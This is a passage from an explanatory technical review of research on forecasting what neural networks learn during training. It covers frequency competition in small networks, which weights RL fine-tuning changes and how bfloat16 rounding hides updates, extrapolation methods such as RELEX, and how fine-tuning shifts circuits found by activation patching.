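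Predictions based only on a network's starting state are less accurate. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied networks in which all the hidden units share one table of numbers for the inputs, so that frequencies compete across the whole network. Only three to five frequencies survive training. A frequency's starting strength had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived across repeated runs, but a strong start didn't guarantee survival in any one run. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency start much stronger than the rest, it survived nearly every time, which shows that starting strength is a cause of survival.

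They also trained a simple classifier to predict which frequencies would survive, using each frequency's starting strength and its growth over the first few steps. It was 83.8% accurate. With numbers from 0 to 58 there are 29 frequencies, and predicting that every one would die out would be right in 83% to 90% of cases. The classifier did no better than that unless the test contained roughly equal numbers of frequencies that survived and frequencies that died out.

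### When memorisation comes first

When researchers hold back some of the pairs for testing, small networks often show *grokking*, in which they get the training examples right early but start to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. He and colleagues produced this by training on 75% of the pairs with strong *weight decay*, the gradual shrinking of weights that Rumelhart and colleagues also used.

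The network first memorised its training pairs. It also got about 70% of the test pairs right, but only those it had trained on in reverse order, such as 3 + 5 after training on 5 + 3. One frequency was already becoming stronger than the others in each unit, though the rest were still present as noise. Weight decay then removed the noise while the leading frequency kept growing, and the test loss fell sharply.

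A forecaster who tracked the frequencies inside the units could have seen the eventual solution forming before accuracy on wholly new pairs showed any sign of the change.

### What does not carry over

These forecasts depend on conditions that large models don't meet. The race between frequencies can be solved only while the weights, which start out tiny, stay small. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training. Kunin and colleagues point out that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps, so their procedure may apply only in particular regimes.

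Both analyses of the race, like Alternating Gradient Flows, also assume a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, which computations are useful for a unit depends on the current outputs of earlier layers, and training is changing those layers too. Saxe and colleagues' formula extends to many layers, but only without nonlinear steps. A network without those steps can compute only what a single grid of weights could.

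He and colleagues also knew in advance to split the weights into waves, because earlier researchers had found waves in trained networks. Wang and colleagues partly remove this dependence on earlier findings by deriving the waves from the training data. For each first number, they tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. In modular addition, these tables are all shifted copies of one another, and waves are the patterns that each such shift only multiplies by a constant.

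They then applied the method to XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. From the data alone, they predicted that the network would learn another set of patterns, made of equal positive and negative blocks, and the trained network did. But XOR is as regular as addition, and a single set of patterns simplifies all of its tables at once, whereas nobody has found anything comparable for English text.

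### Is a general theory possible?

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. Their argument draws on solvable cases and on regularities in networks that nobody can solve. For example, in plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the steepest curvature of the loss typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. Theorists can explain why it stops at that value, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

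Another of their examples helps developers tune large models. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, which is a problem for anyone who can't afford to tune a large model by trial and error. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Developers can now find it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one.

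Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics who complain that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that many more people are working on the problem. This is a fair answer to the claim that the search has already failed, but it gives no reason to expect success.

Simon and colleagues give two replies to sceptics who ask why people should work on theory if AI will soon understand itself better than they do. The first is that they expect human experts to remain involved in any breakthrough, which is a guess about the pace of AI progress. The second is better: people who have to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read for themselves.

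The most serious objection is that the networks theorists understand are much simpler than a language model, and that theorists may lack a theory of data rather than of networks. The successes above support this, because in each one the mathematics of training produced a forecast from a precise description of the data. Saxe and colleagues needed the strengths of the relationships in the data, Kunin and colleagues needed the coefficients of the waves, and Wang and colleagues needed the complete addition table. There is no such description of natural language to start from.

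Simon and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that explaining language models will be a "heavy lift", and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. In the meantime they expect theories of small pieces to be useful, as the learning-rate rule already is. That is a good defence of the research programme, but it is less reassuring to a developer who wants to know what a particular model will learn, because the learning-rate rule works without anyone knowing what is in the data.

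## Forecasting which weights fine-tuning will move

Researchers have compared the weights of dozens of language models before and after fine-tuning. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer and assign the reward.

### Share, size and rank

The three main measures of change in a weight matrix are the share of stored values that differ, the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and the *rank* of the matrix of differences. A matrix has rank 1 if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and rank k if k is the smallest number of rows whose multiples can be added together to make all the others.

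These measures can give opposite answers, as three possible changes to a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns show.

| Change | Share of values altered | Size | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to each value on the diagonal | 0.1% | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| Add 0.00001 to every value | 100% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Add 1 to a single value | 0.0001% | 1 | 1 |

Adding 0.00001 to every value alters the largest share of values but is the smallest change by size. Adding to the diagonal produces a change of the highest possible rank, even though 99.9% of the values stay the same.

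Most studies report *update sparsity*, the share of stored values that are the same after training as before.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public copies of ten language models from before and after RL. The developers had used seven algorithms and had left every weight free to change. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

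The altered weights were spread fairly evenly over all the layers and matrices except the normalisation layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed. A forecaster therefore can't predict which weights will change by naming a few layers.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that a fixed tolerance is unreliable, because models store small numbers more finely than large ones. A weight of 0.001, for example, can move to the next storable value, less than 0.000008 away, and would still count as unchanged. Using an exact comparison on a newer set of models, they found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Two of the models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar mathematics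 scores. RL left 68.3% of the weights unchanged in one, and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% unchanged in the other.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of weights fine-tuning changes depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model would already write, more than on the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with the wrong ones removed, left about 91% of weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changes few weights, but it left only about 7% unchanged in models that had no earlier training on similar text. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference. A developer can therefore roughly forecast the share from the data before the run.

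Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes 81% to 99% of weights, so a forecaster would have to predict which ones will change a lot.

### What rounding hides

Large models usually store their weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Between 0.5 and 1, the gap is 1/256, or about 0.004, so a weight of 0.5 has to rise by about half that, 0.002, before it rounds to a new value.

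Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is common in RL, a change takes roughly the following number of steps to show.

| Weight | Change needed | Steps in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 4 |

If the steps went up and down at random, the weight of 0.5 would typically need almost four million of them.

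Training programs usually keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, which is precise enough to record these steps. They add each update to the 32-bit copy and round the result to bfloat16 for the model's calculations. Some programs save memory by updating the bfloat16 weights directly. Rounding then discards every small step, so the weight of 0.5 never moves, however long training lasts. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, found that the best learning rate also depends on whether the program keeps a 32-bit copy. The best rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers being trained when there is a 32-bit copy, but is inversely proportional to the square root of that number when there isn't.

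*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of the weights during RL on a model with 30 billion parameters. At each step, over 99% of the 32-bit values changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 values did. The figure was 2.4% in another 16-bit format with smaller gaps between values, and under 0.1% in an 8-bit format. The same updates can therefore look dense or extremely sparse, depending on the format used to compare the weights.

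Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. From the sizes of the weights alone, they could predict that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of single-step updates, and the measured figure was about 99%. This suggests that the roughly 70% of weights in one model that Mukherjee and colleagues described as untouched throughout training were unchanged only in their rounded values.

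These figures are for single steps. Over a whole run, small updates add up in the 32-bit copy and eventually change more of the stored weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as RL continues, so a run that leaves 99% of stored weights unchanged at each step can end with only 36% unchanged from the start.

Which weights move also depends on the update rule, as it did in the two-unit network. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, ran the same RL training with Adam and with plain gradient descent. In a model with eight billion parameters, about 91% of weights stayed the same with Adam and 99.99% with gradient descent, although test scores were similar. Adam enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, which probably brings many of those steps over the rounding threshold. In the Qwen models, the changes under gradient descent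 also had less than a third of the effective rank of those under Adam. Effective rank here is the number of directions that account for 99% of a change's squared size.

Predicting which stored weights will change partly means predicting the effects of rounding. This requires knowing the number format, learning rate and optimiser, as well as the starting weights and the data.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

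One way to forecast which weights a run will change is to look at an earlier run from the same starting model. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well this would work by checking how many of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another.

| What differed between the runs | Share of the first run's changed weights that also changed in the second | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
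| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |

The overlap is well above chance in every case, but it is less impressive as a forecast. When only the seed differed, each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Using one run's list to predict the other's would have been correct for 71% of all weights, compared with 63% for predicting that no weight would change.

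Zhu and colleagues compared five public models that different developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. For pairs of these models, they divided the number of weights that training changed in both by the number it changed in at least one. For the matrices in one of the middle layers, the average ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

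For the query matrix in that layer, the ratio was 0.58 and the chance level was 0.43. If every run changed the same share of the weights, these figures imply that the share was about 60%, and that 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another. The resulting forecast would be correct for about 68% of the weights, compared with about 60% for a forecast that all of them would change.

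The rounding calculation also gives a simple baseline that the forecast should outperform, which is to predict that small weights will change. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights were small more often than expected by chance. Every run from the same model starts with the same small weights, so size alone probably explains part of the overlap between runs.

The changes also clustered in certain rows of the query, key and value matrices and in certain columns of attention's output matrix. In one run, these stripes were present after 240 steps and had only become denser by step 1,200. A forecaster may therefore predict rows and columns more accurately than single weights, and more accurately still after seeing the start of the run. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that about three quarters of the positions that changed at the tenth step they recorded had already changed at an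 earlier one, although those earlier steps together had altered less than a tenth of the weights.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain the shared pattern by three "gates" that act on every RL update.

1. **The KL anchor** limits the size of a step. Each RL step makes some of the model's own answers only a little more likely and others less so, which keeps the new model's output probabilities close to the old one's. The usual measure of this closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a step keeps it below K, and μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to changes in the directions of the step, the size of the weight change is at most about √(2K/μ).
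2. **Model geometry** steers the step. A pretrained weight matrix has a few *principal directions*, patterns that account for much of its size. Zhu and colleagues argue that changes along them disturb the outputs a lot, so a step that may disturb the outputs only slightly goes mostly in other directions.
3. **Precision** hides whatever is too small for bfloat16, so that a difference between larger and smaller changes looks like a difference between change and no change.

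The evidence for the precision gate is strong. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as expected if rounding had been hiding small changes. Hu and colleagues' comparison of number formats also supports the precision gate.

The proofs for the KL anchor cover how far a step can go, but not which weights it will change. That part of the account depends on the geometry gate, for which the evidence is less direct. Measuring how sensitive the outputs are in every direction would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used a stand-in. They rebuilt each matrix from its principal directions alone and called the largest entries of the result *principal weights*. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict. It also barely changed the strengths of the principal directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both the strengths and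 the directions much more.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the starting weights cause the pattern. Within each head, attention uses its value and output matrices only in combination, so a programmer can rotate one and undo the rotation in the other, much like the changes to queries and keys described earlier. Each number in the rotated matrices becomes a mixture of several old ones, but the model's outputs stay the same. They did this in one layer of a model with four billion parameters, and in another layer they also shuffled the attention heads. They then trained the altered model and compared which weights changed with those that changed in a run on the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

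The test shows that the pattern depends on how the weights encode the model's function. Two models with identical behaviour can change in different places, so testing a model's behaviour alone would not reveal which of its weights will change. But the test can't separate the effect of a weight's sensitivity from the effect of its size, because a rotation also changes which weights are small.

### A forecast before training

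Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, forecast which weights fine-tuning would move using only the starting model and a set of questions. For each weight, they calculated how much a small change to it would affect the log probability of an answer the model had written. They squared this sensitivity and averaged the squares over 800 answers to get the weight's *Fisher information*, F.

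It is useful because a weight's expected gradient in RL is the average of the sensitivity times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean for its question. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

|expected gradient| ≤ spread of the rewards × √F

where the spread is a standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets half its answers to each question right. The spread is then 0.5, and a weight with an F of 0.0004 can't have an expected gradient above 0.01. Zhang and colleagues derive similar limits for supervised fine-tuning and for *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger one.

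The inequality rules out large gradients where F is small, but it doesn't guarantee them where F is large. To test F in practice, Zhang and colleagues ranked all the weights of a model with 1.7 billion parameters by F, then estimated the gradients on a separate set of questions. The top 1% of weights by F contained 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient, compared with 1% for a random list. The ranking was fairly stable, with about 73% of the top 1% remaining in it after 1,000 steps of training. When they trained only these weights, the model improved about 96% as much as it did with full training.

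This beats chance by a far wider margin than the overlaps between runs do, but it concerns a different question. Under Adam, a large gradient doesn't imply a large change, as the first step of *microgpt* showed. Zhang and colleagues claim their inequality only for single steps, not for the total change over a run.

F also doesn't depend on the reward, so the forecaster can calculate it before anyone has decided what to reward. But this means that, for a given set of questions, the list of weights is the same whether the developer rewards correct answers or flattering ones. The overlap between runs has the same drawback. If models trained on different data change many of the same weights, the forecaster can infer little from their locations about what each model learned. The forecaster has to predict separately what the changed weights will do.

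Other weights could have produced the same improvement as the ones that change. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of a small model's weights, repeating this with 20 selections that barely overlapped. Nearly all of them matched full RL training. Zhang and colleagues had also trained random selections of 1%, but achieved only about a quarter of the full improvement. The results probably differ because Adewuyi and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold for the restricted runs, while Zhang and colleagues left it unchanged.

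### Extrapolating from the start of a run

Other researchers wait until training has started and predict the rest from its first steps. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones and split each matrix of differences into rank-1 components. They kept only the strongest component, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the starting model. On average, these models were 99% as accurate on reasoning tests as the fully trained ones.

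The strongest pattern also changed almost linearly during training. AlphaRL uses this to predict the final pattern from the early part of a run. This can reportedly cut the training needed by a factor of up to 2.5 while keeping over 96% of the final performance.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, developed a similar method called RELEX. It works on each matrix separately.

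1. Save the weights after every step of the early part of the run, and subtract the starting weights from each copy.
2. Find the single pattern of changes that best fits all the copies, with a different multiplier for each.
3. Fit a straight line to the multipliers. For most matrices, the line explained over 98% of their variation.
4. Extend the line to a later step, multiply the pattern by the value there, and add the result to the starting weights.

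Wei and colleagues tried the method on three models and compared each result with a full RL run of 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a mathematics test. The table also includes AlphaRL and a simpler method that draws a straight line through two saved copies of the weights.

| Model | Before RL | Full run | Two-copy line | AlphaRL | RELEX | Part of run used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
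| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 20% |

RELEX matched the full run on two models and came within about a point of it on the largest. AlphaRL did worse in this comparison, though it was given a smaller part of the run than its own reported speed-up implies. How good AlphaRL's results look also depends on the measure. Its models were 94% to 96% as accurate as the fully trained ones, but the models were already 67% to 84% as accurate before RL, and AlphaRL achieved 76% to 82% of the improvement.

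In the smallest model, most of RELEX's improvement had come by step 100. Wei and colleagues observed the first 75 steps, and the weights that RELEX predicted for step 100 already scored 67.8%. Extending the straight line to step 500 added less than four points. The line still worked better than a polynomial, whose score fell to 17.8% at step 200 and to almost nothing after that.

Unlike the lists of changed weights, RELEX predicts a value for every weight. But these test scores measure only whether the predicted weights work as well as the real ones, and many different sets of weights could work equally well.

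*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that weights and outputs change almost linearly during RL. Its method for extrapolating the weights periodically returns to real training so that errors don't build up.

### How one direction can have full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 paper found that the changes made by RL had over 99% of the highest possible rank. This is compatible with a single pattern per matrix, because "rank" means different things in the two results.

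RELEX looks for one pattern across time, and that pattern can have any rank. If every training step added 0.001 to each value on the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a single pattern of rank 1,000 would describe the whole run perfectly.

AlphaRL takes a rank-1 pattern within each matrix, but the rank of the whole change also counts every other pattern, however weak and however little it affects the outputs. Cai and colleagues tested how well the model reasons with only the strongest pattern, after enlarging it. Their result would hold even if thousands of weak patterns remained.

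Rounding can also raise the rank. Suppose training adds 0.001 to all four values of this small matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Row 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The true change has rank 1, since both rows of differences are the same. In bfloat16, however, an increase smaller than about 0.002 leaves a weight of 0.5 unchanged, so only the two small weights change. The stored differences are roughly 0 and 0.001 in row 1, and 0.001 and 0 in row 2. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. In a large matrix, the same rounding can turn a low-rank change into one that looks sparse and has nearly full rank.

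These results also don't conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that RL avoids principal directions, because those directions are the strongest patterns in the starting weights, while AlphaRL uses the strongest pattern in the change RL makes to those weights.

Extrapolation has two limits as a forecasting method. First, Cai and colleagues found neither a dominant pattern nor linear growth in supervised fine-tuning or distillation, where the changes were also ten to a hundred times larger. Second, the run must already have begun, with the real data and reward. After the first 15% of the run, a developer can estimate where the weights are heading, but only if they keep moving in the same direction, and linear extrapolation can't predict when they will change direction.

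## Forecasting which components will do the new work

Researchers who want to forecast which parts of a model will produce a new behaviour usually start from methods for *localisation*, which means finding the parts that produce an existing behaviour. The standard approach is to change something inside the model and measure how the output changes.

### Swapping activations

A good language model continues "John and Mary sat down to dinner, and Mary passed the salt to" with "John". If John does the passing instead, the right continuation is "Mary". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the first prompt again with one attention head's output replaced by its value from the second prompt. If the model becomes less sure of "John", the head matters for this task, and the size of the drop measures its effect. *How to use and interpret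 activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including interchange intervention and causal tracing.

The direction of the swap affects which heads the researcher can identify. If either of two heads could supply the answer alone, spoiling just one changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Restoring one head's good value in a run on the second prompt would reveal its role. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one has little effect, but spoiling one disrupts the answer.

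Patching every component separately takes a run for each, which, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out, can be too expensive for the largest models. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation on first prompt − activation on second prompt) × gradient

The gradient here measures how much nudging the activation, rather than a parameter, would change the output score.

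Suppose an activation a adds 4 × max(0, a − 1) to the score for "John", and that a is 1.5 on the first prompt and 1.2 on the second. The gradient at 1.2 is 4, so the estimate is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which matches the true effect of 2.0 − 0.8. But if a were 0.9 on the second prompt, the gradient there would be zero, so the estimate would be zero although the true effect would be 2.0. Kramár and colleagues found two ways attribution patching can miss important components, and proposed a corrected version.

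### Locating first, then training

The components in these studies are usually attention heads, or single weight matrices from the heads and the *MLP* layers (blocks of hidden units that process each token separately). A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carries out a task.

Some developers find a task's circuit in the starting model, freeze everything else and fine-tune only the circuit. They use this *locate-then-tune* approach to remove dangerous knowledge, correct facts or teach a skill while leaving other abilities alone. It relies on an implicit forecast that the same components will matter for the task before and after training. If the model can't do the task yet, there may be no circuit to find.

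An early warning came from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle", for example, cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see where the missing information came back. Finally, they overwrote each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes one matrix in a chosen layer.

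Hase and colleagues found that at layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between how much of a fact they had traced to the layer and how well the edit worked was −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Much of that variation probably came from the last layer, since average success was above 96% at every other layer they tested. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. But ROME edits whichever layer the researcher chooses, so the experiment doesn't show where ordinary training would put a new fact.

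### Strengthened circuits and wrappers

Two studies of fine-tuning were more encouraging. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents, then asked what was in one of them. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that answered 66% of the questions correctly with the other heads disabled, the same share as the whole model.

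Prakash and colleagues tested two versions of the model that they or others had fine-tuned on arithmetic, and both answered 82% correctly. The original circuit's 72 heads alone, with their fine-tuned weights, got 73% and 72%. Copying activations from the fine-tuned circuits into the original model also improved its answers, which suggests that the heads were doing the same job better. But a new search of the fine-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. A forecaster who had listed the original circuit would have been right about nearly every head but missed more than half of the new circuit.

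In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks to count the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. Networks that had rarely been trained to count b before fine-tuning learned the shortcut of counting a and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition to an existing ability a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 hidden units restored the ability to count a.

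They found something similar in models that wrote children's stories. Fine-tuning had cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12% in two models, the same share as in a third model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first two models put them in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the third.

Existing circuits can also help predict side effects. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained networks on two copying tasks. The schedule of the pretraining data determined whether the tasks came to rely on the same component or on different ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one of the tasks. Networks that used the same component for both tasks were more likely to refuse the other task too. Finding a shared component before fine-tuning is therefore a reason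 to expect that changing one task will also affect the other.

### Circuits that move during training

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits throughout supervised fine-tuning, not just at the start and end. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on five tasks: arithmetic, logical expressions, the sentiment of film reviews, ambiguous references and the choice between "he" and "she". Alongside each task, they trained on science questions to preserve the model's other abilities. They made ten passes over the data and measured the circuit 20 times in each.

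Their first measure, *circuit distance*, adds up how much the effect of each connection has changed:

circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect after − effect before|

If three connections start with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and end with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. Chen and colleagues divide this distance by the range of effects to compare tasks.

The second measure, *circuit stability*, indicates how settled a circuit is. It is the correlation between two rankings of the circuit's connections by effect. Each ranking comes from finding the circuit with a different random sample of a fifth of the task's data. Stability is 1 if the rankings are identical and near zero if they are unrelated.

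The table gives distances for Mistral-7B, in the paper's normalised units. For the last three rows, the researchers trained only on examples the model already answered correctly.

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Logical expressions | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Film reviews, already mastered | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Ambiguous references, already mastered | 1.06 | 0.82 |
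| "He" or "she", already mastered | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Circuits moved less on mastered tasks, but still moved a good deal. Attention components moved further than MLP components except in the last row, and their rankings were usually less stable. Training on more examples made the circuits more stable but hardly affected how far they moved. Preserving more tasks at once made the circuits move further.

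These distances probably overstate how much work passed from one component to another. If the three effects in the earlier example had all doubled, the distance would have been 1.0, more than before, even though every connection kept its place. The circuits are also noisy. On arithmetic, the stability of the attention connections was only 0.45, so two samples would give different circuits even without training in between. The distance is also a sum, so it may be larger for attention partly because a model has many more attention components.

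Comparing tasks avoids the last problem. Attention distances were 1.65 and 1.54 for two tasks that depend on a skill (continuing a repeated pattern and reversing a list), but 1.15 and 1.20 for two tests of factual knowledge. MLP distances were about twice as large for the skill tasks as for the factual ones. A forecast based on the starting circuit should therefore work better for facts than for skills.

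Chen and colleagues also tested the locate-then-tune approach. They selected 800 components from the starting circuit, froze the rest and trained on arithmetic. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 randomly chosen components with the same mix of attention and MLP. Localisation did slightly better than random choice only when they selected 3,000 or more components, nearly 80% of the total.

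They argue that earlier successes came mostly from tasks that depend on knowledge, whose circuits stay in the same place. As evidence, they trained models to forget either biological knowledge or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. Training the located components scored 73.6% for forgetting the biology, compared with 71.6% for random ones. For the skill, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%. The gap is larger for knowledge, as predicted, but two percentage points on one test is weak support for such a general explanation.

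A further experiment gives a better reason to keep looking for a forecast. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then went back to the starting model and trained only that circuit's components. This clearly outperformed training the components identified from the starting model. Knowing the right components therefore helped, but the researchers had to finish training once to find them.

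### Why not just use the first gradient?

Gradients at the start of training show where training will push first, so they may help forecast which components will do the new work. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, methods that used gradients tended to produce lists that fit the later circuits better.

At the level of single weights, however, *GEM* (Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest gradients were a poor guide to which weights to train. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients gave three models average scores of 64.4, 71.4 and 83.4 across seven language tasks, while training a random 0.1% gave 66.3, 75.0 and 84.2.

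Their method scored higher than both, at 68.9, 77.5 and 85.5. It divides each gradient by the size of its weight, so a small weight with a moderate gradient can outrank a large one, and it selects more weights in some layers than in others. This variation across layers seems essential. When Kang and colleagues took the same number of weights from every layer, choosing weights by the ratio did worse than choosing at random in every comparison they reported.

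### Extrapolating from a trial run

After working on *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Zhu and Wang tried to forecast the later circuit. Their method, described in *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), uses a short trial run to estimate how each component's importance will change. It has five steps.

1. Fine-tune the model once through a random 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. Call the resulting change in the weights Δ.
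2. Use attribution patching to compute each component's score E in the starting model.
3. Calculate S, the rate at which that score changes as the weights change.
4. Assume that full training will go K times as far in the same direction, and calculate S again at that point.
5. Use the formula below to forecast each component's score, average the forecasts over ten values of K, and rank the components.

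E after training ≈ E now + ½ × [S(start) + S(start + KΔ)] × KΔ

The formula averages the rates at the two ends and multiplies by the distance, as you might estimate how far a car has travelled from its speeds at the start and end of a journey. The following example applies it to two invented components when K is 40.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Score now | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change per Δ at the start | 0.01 | 0.02 |
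| Change per Δ at 40Δ | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Forecast score | 0.5 + 0 × 40 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.04 × 40 = 1.7 |

Component A matters more now, but the formula ranks B first. In the experiments, the extrapolated part was at least ten times larger than the starting score, even for the top-ranked components. The ranking therefore depended almost entirely on the change extrapolated from the trial run rather than on what the components did beforehand.

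This makes the assumption of a straight path important. The paper's mathematical argument for the second S assumes a fixed direction, but real training need not follow one. Cai and colleagues, whose extrapolation of RL appeared in the previous section, did not find linear growth in supervised fine-tuning. A simpler alternative to the formula is to add KΔ to the starting weights and run attribution patching directly on the resulting model. The formula approximates the scores that the components would have in that model, so comparing the two sets of scores would show whether the formula adds anything.

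The method also needs a suitable K. Chen, Zhu and Wang tried values from 0 to 100 and compared the resulting rankings with those from a fully fine-tuned model. Values from 10 to 80 worked well for arithmetic and logic, where the model started with almost no correct answers, and values below 10 worked best for tasks it could already do. They also built a small predictor that estimates K from the starting model's activations, but they trained it using overlap with fully fine-tuned models. So although the trial run takes little compute, the published method still partly depends on finishing training first.

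### Training results

The main test trained only the top-ranked components and measured how well the model learned. In one version, the researchers trained the top 20% of individual weights (which the paper calls "neurons") in Mistral-7B. The table gives that model's accuracy on arithmetic.

| Weights trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 15.66% |
| Random choice | 43.77% |
| Located before training | 55.83% |
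| Located after the trial run | 87.16% |
| Located by extrapolation | 98.79% |

The extrapolated list did best by a wide margin. On problems with longer numbers or more steps, accuracy fell sharply with the lists from before training and after the trial run, but much less with the extrapolated list.

However, the first row makes these results hard to interpret as a test of the forecast. The problems were multiple choice with seven options, so guessing would score about 14%. Training all the weights scored barely higher than that, while training a random fifth of them scored nearly three times as high as training them all. Restricting training evidently helped a lot under these settings, whichever weights the researchers chose. The learning rate could change the comparison, as with the random selections in the previous section, because the best rate may differ between training every weight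 and training a fifth of them.

In a second version, the researchers ranked whole matrices and used *LoRA*, which trains a low-rank addition to each matrix instead of the matrix itself. Matrices placed higher in the ranking got additions of higher rank. Accuracy on arithmetic was 76.41% with a random ranking, 83.52% with the ranking from before training, 99.60% with the ranking from after the trial run, and 100% with extrapolation. On logical expressions, even the random ranking achieved 99.64%, so that task was a poor test of forecast quality.

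A list of components can help a model learn even if ordinary training would have used different ones. The list might contain weights that are easy to train, or leave out weights whose changes do damage. Such a list would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't show that the method had predicted the outcome of training.

### How many components did it find?

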